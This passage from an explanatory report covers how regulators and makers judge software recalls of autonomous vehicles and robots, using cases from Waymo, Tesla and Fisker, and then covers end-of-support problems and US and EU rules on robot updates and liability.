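The recall report defined the defect by its first cause, but parents and the police care about every car that passes a stopped bus. A remedy can therefore fully correct the reported defect and still leave cars passing stopped buses. NHTSA asked Waymo about any passing of a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason, which is the better definition for judging whether the remedy worked.

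### How many quiet days are enough

Twelve citations in 51 days are a rate *λ* of 0.235 a day. By the rule of three, the number of quiet days needed to rule out that a fraction *f* of that rate remains is

*n* = ln 20 / (*λf*)

The next table gives this number at 95 percent confidence. The last column treats the 37 weekdays in the same period as school days.

| Share of the old rate to rule out | Quiet days | Quiet school days |
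| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it (no change) | 13 | 10 |
| Half | 26 | 19 |
| A tenth | 128 | 93 |
| A hundredth | 1,274 | 924 |

About 13 days without a citation would therefore show that the update had reduced the rate, and about 26 would show that it had more than halved it. Showing a 99 percent reduction would take about five school years, by which time Waymo would have replaced the software many times. The rate before the update is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 citations. Allowing for this raises the 13 days to 15 and the 26 days to 29.

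Counting calendar days is misleading because of school holidays. The thirteen days from 18 to 30 November 2025, starting the day after Waymo finished the update, include only four school days in a district that closes for the whole week of Thanksgiving. Even if the update had no effect, there would be a 27 percent chance of no citations in four school days. The required ten school days would end on 8 December, three days after Waymo announced the recall and called its fixes sufficient.

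techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that the Austin district alleged another incident on 1 December, so those days do not seem to have been free of incidents. With one incident in the period, ruling out "no change" takes 15 school days instead of ten.

Fleet growth distorts the comparison too. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars when it began its first investigation in October 2025 (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)), but the recall two months later covered 3,067. Some of this difference may be because the first estimate was rough. If a fleet grows by half and each car passes stopped school buses half as often, citations fall by only a quarter. Encounters with stopped school buses would be a better measure of exposure than days, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car.

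Waymo rolled out the hotfix gradually between 5 and 17 November, so a citation on 14 November could involve a car with or without it. NHTSA therefore also asked which software version each car was running during each incident. But at the old rate, the whole fleet would receive only about three citations in those 13 days, too few to compare cars with the hotfix to those without it. Waymo's own field monitoring, which found the first case without a citation, could supply more events.

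### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars with the fifth-generation driving system. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

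Even if the fix reduced the rate of incidents, most of them could still have come after it, because that period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about 45 school days, and roughly 170 school days passed between the fix and the query. If the rate had stayed the same, nearly 80 percent of the incidents should have come after the fix. If it had fallen by half, about 65 percent should have. Even if it had fallen by almost three quarters, a small majority would have come after the fix. Without the totals, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which of these is closest.

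Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. If that count is complete, and if the police and school districts have kept watching as closely as before, this is good evidence of improvement. April to early November includes about 100 school days, in which the old rate would have produced about 32 citations. Zero citations would put the current rate below a tenth of the old one. However, this would not show that the November 2025 update was adequate, since incidents continued for months afterwards and later changes may have solved the problem.

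NHTSA has to separate these possibilities in its query. If most of the later incidents involved wrong answers from remote staff, the update may have fixed the fault it was meant to fix, and Waymo would need another remedy for the staff errors. If cars with the hotfix still moved off to make way for buses, the remedy failed.

### Flooded roads and the limits of restrictions

A maker that has no software fix yet can restrict a machine's operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks in which it may work. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026 by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It made the change after an empty car in San Antonio detected deep water on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists these limits as an interim remedy for 3,791 cars. NHTSA replied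 on 11 May that the final remedy was missing and required an amended report (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)).

The restriction was quick to apply, but it depended on predicting where water would collect. Later in May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reported. Flooding also stopped its San Francisco service in November.

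A restriction also keeps the machines away from the hazard they would need to meet to test the software. If cars stay off roads that may flood, a month without incidents shows that the restriction is working but provides no evidence about how the cars would behave in water. To judge the software, the maker has to count only the time when the machines could meet the hazard. For rare or dangerous hazards, it should test the new software in staged trials before lifting the restriction.

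### Two recalls over closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway closures show that a hazard can return after a remedy seems to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

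This remedy addressed several causes. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it handled planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

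The 13 cases before this recall happened on only three days, because several cars often entered the same closure, so it is safer to count them as three events in 38 days. Rivers reported that the eleven cases that led to the November recall began on 1 October. If Waymo really had no cases from 25 June to 30 September, the gap lasted 98 days. A gap that long would have only about a 2 percent chance of occurring if the rate had not changed, even allowing for the small number of earlier events.

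Anyone who applied a simple statistical test at the end of September would therefore have concluded that the remedy had worked. It may have worked for the closures that cars encountered during the summer. New road layouts, more freeway driving or a later software release could explain why the problem returned, but the published filings do not show which. A period without recurrences is evidence of a remedy's success only for the conditions and software in that period.

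On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, concluding that the danger had continued despite corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

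Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market and filed a new recall. It was still developing the remedy in late November. By then, it had restricted freeway driving three times in one year, twice by its own choice and once after an order from California. That order matters because a maker that judges its own remedy also decides when to lift the restriction, and each week off the freeways costs it money.

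Waymo's other recall that month followed a collision. An officer had directed a car at an intersection and was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Counting days without a collision is almost useless here, because the collision rate before the update can't be known from a single collision. Engineers can instead run a test 300 times in which someone in uniform stops a car and a van then passes between them. If the car never moves off too early, they can be 95 percent confident that it does so in less than 1 percent of such cases.

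### Tesla's optional remedy

A recall's completion rate shows little about whether the remedy worked. Tesla's recall 23V-838, a software update to reduce Autopilot misuse, reached 98.8 percent of two million cars. Tesla began sending out the update, which added more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers, in December 2023. NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, after crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests had raised doubts about the remedy. By early May, it had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software.

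Twenty crashes in a fleet of two million don't show whether the update reduced misuse. To judge that, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, using miles driven on Autopilot on similar roads and the same definition of a crash. But the crashes were a good reason to look closer, because the recall was supposed to prevent drivers from misusing the system in this way.

NHTSA also objected that part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and that a driver could easily switch it off again. Suppose 30 percent of drivers use a setting that prevents half of their misuse crashes. If those drivers are typical, such crashes fall by only 15 percent across the fleet, even though nearly every car has the software. The reduction is smaller still if careless drivers, who most need the setting, are less likely to switch it on.

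Tesla had meanwhile released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and NHTSA asked why they were not part of the recall. Such updates leave gaps in the public record and make the remedy hard to evaluate. If crashes fall after three updates in four months, nobody can tell how much the recall update contributed, or whether a driver who reverses one of the changes loses most of the benefit.

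NHTSA had announced no result by the end of 2025, 20 months after it opened the query. A fleet that gets a release every eight weeks would have had about ten releases in that time. An investigation this slow can still establish what went wrong, but it cannot be the main protection against an inadequate remedy.

### Whether recalls suit software that makers have already replaced

Waymo argues that existing recall procedures do not fit software that it improves continuously, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). Some of the procedure is unnecessary for its fleet, because Waymo owns the cars and has no other owners to notify, and it had finished both the school bus update and the hand-signal update before it filed the recalls. The word "recall" also misleads people. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School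 Buses* (2026) reported that the school bus recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road, but Waymo had actually updated them over the network weeks earlier. If every filing brings such coverage, a maker has a reason to describe a safety fix as a routine improvement.

The school bus case is also a good argument for keeping recalls. The public learned from the filing which release caused the fault, how two parts of the software interacted, and when Waymo installed the correction. With the completion date, outsiders can tell whether an incident happened before or after the fix. Without a recall, NHTSA could still have investigated the cars, but it would have had no formal remedy to judge. According to Wilson, NHTSA holds that a remedy must be shown to remove the safety risk, however quickly the maker can deliver it.

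Removing the recall requirement for software would therefore be a mistake. It would make more sense to drop owner letters for fleets that the maker operates itself and to require evidence that the remedy works. Current reports focus on how many machines have received the remedy. In a connected fleet, every machine can have it before the first report is due, while the harder question of whether it works remains open.

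### What a remedy test should contain

The maker of the invented fleet could attach a test plan to every recall. For a policy that sometimes overlooks crouching people, the plan would require the maker to do the following:

1. Sort the known incidents by cause and state which causes the update does not address.
2. Reproduce the behaviour with the old release, then repeat the same trials with the new one on revisions A, B and C. The trials should include variations, such as a person half hidden by a cart.
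3. Choose the measure of exposure, the reduction to demonstrate and the required number of quiet hours before sending the update.
4. Record the release that each robot was running at every incident, and exclude hours in which a restriction kept the robot away from people.
5. Collect incidents from sources that the update cannot affect, such as the laser scanner and reports from customers.
6. Repeat the trials with every later release, because a new policy can bring the old fault back.

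To show that it meets the safety case's limit of one miss in 1,000 approaches, the new policy has to complete about 3,000 approaches to a crouching dummy on each revision without a miss. The trials take a few weeks at most if several test robots share them, and the maker can keep the robots in service out of busy aisles in the meantime.

The maker also needs evidence from normal work. Suppose that under the old policy, the scanner had to stop a robot once per 50,000 hours in front of a crouching person the policy had overlooked. After the maker lifts the restriction, the fleet must run for 150,000 hours without such a stop to show that the rate has fallen, which takes five and a half days. Showing that the rate is below a tenth of its old value takes 1.5 million hours without a stop, almost the full eight weeks until the next release. The evidence can then support the next policy only if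 staged trials show that the next policy handles crouching people at least as well as the current one.

The regulator should publish the number of incidents and encounters before and after the update, removing customers' names if necessary. It should also decide in advance what happens if the remedy fails the test. For the invented fleet, one confirmed miss in normal work could bring back the restriction on the affected revision the same day, while engineers check whether the robot had the new release and whether the cause is one they have already corrected.

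## Ending support and retiring robots

The maker can repeat such trials only while it exists and still supports the robot. A robot may have to be retired years before its motors wear out because nobody sends it security fixes, its cloud service closes or its maker goes bankrupt. Support costs more per robot as fewer robots with the same hardware revision remain in use, which gives makers a reason to end it early. European law will soon require a stated support period for many robots, but that duty covers security flaws. Nobody has to keep correcting a learned policy after its maker goes out of business.

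### Why a working robot may have to stop

Replacement safety parts can become unavailable while a robot is still in service. Suppliers often stop making particular relays and controllers well within the 20-year mission time of ISO 13849-1. If a technician can get only a newer safety controller, someone has to validate the safety functions again.

A robot's computer may also be too weak to run newer policies. The invented fleet's 6-gigabyte policy fits into 8 gigabytes of memory, but a successor with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The maker can compress the successor by storing each weight in half a byte, but the compressed policy may move the robot differently and needs its own tests.

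Robots also contain software from other companies. When the supplier of the operating system or the main chip stops issuing security fixes, the robot's maker has to write them itself or leave known vulnerabilities unpatched. Leaving them unpatched may be tolerable for a robot that works offline behind a fence, but hardly for one on a hospital's network.

Some robots need the maker's servers for speech, maps or permission to start. If the servers shut down, or the digital certificate that identifies the robot expires, an otherwise working robot may not start. A government can also restrict a robot's updates or spare parts, as the United States did in 2026.

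### What support costs as a revision shrinks

Each configuration needs its own trials, whether 1,000 robots use it or 100. In the invented fleet, comparing the old and new policies on 20 kinds of task takes about 6,080 robot hours per revision. At an assumed $50 an hour for the test robot and the person who resets the scene, one round costs $304,000. With *m* releases a year, a cost *F* per round and *N* robots, the yearly cost per robot is

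*c* = *mF* / *N*

| Revision A robots left | Release every eight weeks | One release a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $300 |
| 500 | $4,000 | $600 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $3,000 |

The test cost per robot rises tenfold as the number of robots on a revision falls from 1,000 to 100. If customers will pay at most $5,000 per robot a year for software support, covering the test costs of a release every eight weeks takes about 395 robots. Covering those of a yearly release takes about 61. Each customer who drops support raises the cost for the others, so the last few hundred robots may lose support quickly.

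Monitoring also gets weaker as the fleet shrinks. The CUSUM chart would take four and a half weeks to signal a doubling of warning events with 1,000 robots, but most of a year with 100.

### Updating, freezing, upgrading or withdrawing

Suppose 100 revision A robots remain, each with three years of planned life left. A new robot costs $60,000, or $5,000 per year of service. A technician can fit revision B's computer and cameras to an old robot for $6,000.

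| Choice | Cost per robot over three years | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release every eight weeks | $59,300 | The maker cuts tests to save money |
| One release a year | $9,100 | Known errors stay for up to a year |
| Frozen policy, narrower operating conditions | Mostly security fixes | The surroundings change and the policy doesn't |
| Upgrade to revision B hardware | $8,300 | The result differs from a real revision B |
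| Withdrawal | $15,000 in lost service | Staff go back to lifting by hand |

The upgrade is cheap if the robots can share their test costs with 2,500 others. They still have old gearboxes and brakes, so revision B's policy may move them differently. If trials show that it does, they become a fourth configuration, and the 100 owners again pay for all its tests.

Freezing the policy works best in a building that rarely changes. Lowering the speed limit from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second shortens the stopping distance from 1.05 to 0.34 metres, which gives some protection against errors that nobody will correct. The maker can keep sending security fixes without changing the weights, and can repeat the self-test with stored pictures after each fix. If the frozen policy has a known dangerous error that a restriction cannot contain, the robots should leave service.

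Tesla has faced the same choice with millions of cars. From 2019 until early 2023, it built cars with its third-generation driving computer and sold many of them with the promise of full self-driving. Its newer software later became too demanding for that computer. In January 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla would have to replace the computers of customers who had bought the self-driving package, and called the task painful and difficult. That October, Tesla's finance chief instead described plans for a reduced version of the new software that would run on the old computer. The cars still drive normally, but customers who bought the package lose an ability they were promised. Newer Teslas also have different cameras, so an old car with a replacement computer would still not match a configuration that Tesla already tests.

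### What happened to orphaned machines

The American carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, when its Ocean electric car had about 11,000 owners. According to Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company*, nearly every system in the car, including the brakes and airbags, periodically needed to connect to Fisker's servers.

American Lease, a New York company, agreed to buy Fisker's 3,000-plus unsold cars. An executive told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the agreement covered cloud software only for American Lease's own cars, so private owners had to arrange their own access. Just before a court hearing in October, American Lease learned that Fisker could not transfer the cars' data to a server it did not own. InsideEVs reported that American Lease therefore expected to lose remote updates and diagnostics.

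Electrek reports that American Lease paid another $2.5 million for the source code and cloud access and agreed to extend the service to private owners, but that nobody signed that agreement. The company later asked the owners' association to pay 58 percent of the running costs and refused to supply itemised invoices. Private owners lost their remote connection, and the dispute blocked a software recall.

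Electrek does not name the recall. Fisker's filings for two software recalls suggest a delay rather than a permanent stop. The table shows the share of cars remedied, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V404* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623* (2026).

| End of | Loss of drive power (6,864 cars) | Reduced regenerative braking (7,745 cars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 42% | 22% |
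| December 2024 | 51% | 45% |
| March 2025 | 90% | 97% |
| September 2025 | 100% | 99% |
| December 2025 | 100% | 100% |

A perfect completion rate is hard to believe. Fisker reported no car as scrapped, stolen or unreachable, yet according to Electrify News' *The Real Cost of Fisker's Bankruptcy*, 20 percent of Oceans could not complete an update over the network. Technicians may have updated those cars by hand, but many owners could not get service because independent workshops lacked Fisker's diagnostic tool.

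Recalls that needed a new part had lower completion rates. *Water pump failure can cause loss of drive power* reports a rate of about 60 percent for the water pumps, and *Door handles can stick and fail to open* reports about the same rate for the door handles.

Fisker had planned to make owners pay for recall repairs. The US Justice Department told the court that this was illegal, according to Reuters' *Making customers pay for Fisker vehicles recall repairs is illegal, says DOJ* (2024). In the final liquidation plan, Fisker's estate took on the cost of parts and labour, InsideEVs reported. But an estate can pay only while it has money, and a dangerous error in a learned policy may first appear years after the court has closed the case.

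The owners have since built a support network. Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026) describes independent technicians, outside parts suppliers and an update for the controller that lets a phone serve as a key. It also warns that manufacturing flaws have left some cars unusable, and that insurers have written off others after minor accidents because parts are scarce. Tsui's *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* (2026) reports that Comma AI, an outside company, now offers hands-free driving for the Ocean. A machine that its maker no longer supports can therefore get a new learned policy from a company that had no part in its original tests.

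Moxie, a $799 children's robot, relied on a language model in the cloud to hold conversations. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024, the robots were about to lose that ability. Embodied then released OpenMoxie, a program that owners could run on their own computers, and sent the robots an update that let them connect to it. Owners had to install the update while the company's servers still worked. This method suits a tabletop talking robot better than one that carries boxes, because Moxie can't crush anyone if its home server is badly configured.

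Withdrawing Second Sight's Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people limited vision, would have required surgery on its users. More than 350 people had received one when the company stopped making it in 2019, and the company laid off most of its staff the following year. The implants stayed in people's eyes, but the glasses and video processor that drove them could break, and users had to seek spares from doctors and other patients. A robot that a disabled person depends on would pose the same problem, so its maker needs to stock spare parts before ending production.

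General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, about 14 months after the San Francisco accident. Cruise had not sold any of the cars to customers, so nobody was left with a car that needed its servers. In 2025, General Motors put a few of the cars back on highways, with human drivers, to help develop driver assistance. An operator that owns its whole fleet can take it off the road in a day, which is much harder once a maker has sold robots to hundreds of customers.

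### American limits on foreign-made humanoids

The US measure of 28 July 2026 against foreign-made mobile robots does not require anyone to switch off a robot already in use, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC authorised before that date. The waiver described earlier, which runs until at least 1 January 2029, also covers updates that only keep a device working.

Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, a law firm's analysis, explains which robots the FCC measure covers. They must move over the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and software for control or data collection. The definition of software explicitly includes "machine-learning model weights". Cars, medical devices and fixed industrial arms are exempt.

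Whether a robot counts as American depends on where it is produced, regardless of the owner's nationality. It generally qualifies if it is assembled in the United States and more than 65 percent of its component cost is domestic. That threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

It is unclear which updates to a learned policy the FCC waiver permits. An update that helps a humanoid recognise crouching people should qualify because it reduces harm to consumers, but one that teaches the robot to carry meal trays may not, since the robot worked without that skill.

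Hardware is a bigger obstacle because the waiver does not cover a new computer or camera, so the owner of an ageing foreign robot may be unable to upgrade it. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that Intel asked for an exception because it feared that robots in its chip factories would miss equipment updates. The FCC granted one for a year, Reuters reported on 22 October (*FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*, 2026). The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* describes a waiver from the same week, presumably Intel's, as the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot.

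The permanent rules are still pending, and the FCC may well extend the waiver before it expires. The FCC's waiver for foreign drones originally ran until January 2027, but the agency extended it to 2029 after less than four months.

### Support periods and liability in Europe

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to handle security flaws during a stated support period. Its main duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. The support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. For the invented fleet, 12 years would be the natural choice.

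When it sells the robot, the maker has to state the month and year in which support ends. Security updates are generally free, and each must stay available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later. A maker that is about to close must inform the authorities and, as far as it can, its users. The Act does not require it to pay someone else to continue support.

The Act excludes cars, medical devices, certified aviation products, marine equipment and products made solely for defence, most of which have their own security rules. It therefore covers warehouse and household robots but not driverless taxis or a robot authorised to feed patients. The support duty does not apply to robots sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later.

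Even for the robots it covers, this law leaves out much of the support a learned policy needs. For example, an error that makes a robot overlook crouching people is not a security flaw, because no attacker is involved. A maker could therefore send every security fix for 12 years without correcting it.

Liability gives a robot's maker a reason to correct defects. The EU Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software and AI, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

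Under the directive, a maker is usually not liable if the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. It loses this defence if the defect was caused by an update under its control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not itself require anyone to send updates, and the maker is generally not responsible if an owner fails to install one.

| Time limit | Length | When it starts |
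| --- | --- | --- |
| For bringing a claim | 3 years | When the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
| For the maker's liability | 10 years | When the product goes on the market or into service |
| For injuries that are slow to appear | 25 years | When the product goes on the market or into service |

A substantial modification, which can be a software update, restarts the 10-year period. Suppose a robot in the invented fleet enters service in January 2027 and works until 2039. If its maker never substantially modifies it, the maker's liability under the directive ends in January 2037. At the target rate, the fleet would seriously injure about two people in its last two years, and neither could claim under this law. If the maker fully retrained the policy in 2036, and a court considered that a substantial modification, liability could continue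 until 2046.

This gives a maker a reason to stop retraining policies for old robots just as wear makes errors more likely. During the first ten years, the maker has a reason to keep retraining them, because it could be liable for failing to provide a safety update. Starting the 10-year period at the end of the stated support period would remove the gap.

The directive covers a warehouse worker's injury but not damage to shelves used only for business. It is also of little use against a bankrupt, uninsured maker, although an injured person can often claim against the importer if the maker is outside the European Union.

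### A planned retirement

The maker of the invented fleet could prepare for the end before it sells the first robot:

1. State separate end dates at sale for new policies, security fixes and spare parts.
2. Remind customers two years before each date and offer them an upgrade, a frozen release or a return.
3. Send a final release that works without the cloud, after testing it with the network disconnected.
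4. When a robot leaves service, copy its record of releases, repairs and incidents to an archive.
5. Revoke the robot's keys, so that neither the fleet's servers nor the building's doors and lifts accept it.
6. Erase its recordings, maps and policy. If the storage is encrypted, destroying the encryption key is enough.
7. Remove the battery and secure the arm, or prepare the robot for resale.

The final release needs a safe mode designed for when nobody will answer a call for help. In that mode, the robot could work at half speed, use only a map stored on board, and put down its load and stop if a person does not respond within a minute. The robot's certificates must remain valid for its whole service life. The records have to outlast the robot, because a claim for an injury that is slow to appear may arrive 25 years after the robot entered service.

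A third party should hold what another company would need to continue supporting the robots. For Fisker's cars, the source code alone was not enough, because the cloud data could not be transferred and workshops lacked the diagnostic tool. For a learned policy, the deposit should include the weights, the training software and recordings, the test cases with their pass marks, the calibration tools and the signing keys. Using the keys could require two of three custodians to act together, so that one thief or dishonest employee could not sign software for the fleet.

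The contract should name the events that release the deposit, such as bankruptcy or 90 days without a fix for a known dangerous fault. Once a year, an outside engineer should build a software release from the deposit and run it on one robot, since nobody can be sure the stored files are complete until someone has used them.

Resale transfers robots to owners the maker doesn't know. A restaurant that buys robots at auction may use them around children, although the maker tested them only around trained staff. Before the sale, the seller should tell the buyer about support end dates, open recalls and operating conditions. After a reset, the robot could stay in safe mode until the new owner registers and confirms where it will work.

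### Cost, secrecy and owners' rights

A young company may be able to afford all this. Suppose the fund has to pay for one tested release a year on each of three revisions for three years, and for ten engineers at $200,000 a year each. The tests cost $2.7 million and the engineers $6 million, which comes to about $1,750 for each of the 5,000 robots sold, or 3 percent of the assumed price. The company could collect the money with each sale or buy insurance, but it has to set the money aside where creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy.

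The policy may also be the maker's most valuable secret. Electrek argues that a carmaker that fails should have to make its software public. That would help owners most, but outside suppliers wrote much of the safety-critical software in Fisker's Ocean, so Fisker could not simply give it away. Publishing a strong robot's policy would also help attackers look for images that make it fail. A sealed deposit exposes less, though the maker has to get its suppliers' consent before it sells any robots.

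Owners have reason to distrust a maker that can disable their machines. Squire Patton Boggs describes a case, cited by the US government, in which a foreign manufacturer got into a dispute with a distributor and remotely disabled power inverters it had already sold. A robot maker with the same ability could use safety as an excuse to block independent repairs or ruin the second-hand market.

The sales contract can let the maker disable robots only for an open recall or a measured hazard, and forbid disabling them over unpaid bills or parts from another supplier. An independent engineer should be able to review each decision to disable a robot. If the maker is gone, the custodian has to be able to unlock robots after a repair.

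Owners should also be free to replace the policy after support ends, provided they take over the maker's responsibility for the robot's behaviour. They may not need another neural network, since an arm with sound brakes and a working scanner can still move boxes between two fixed points under a hand-written program.
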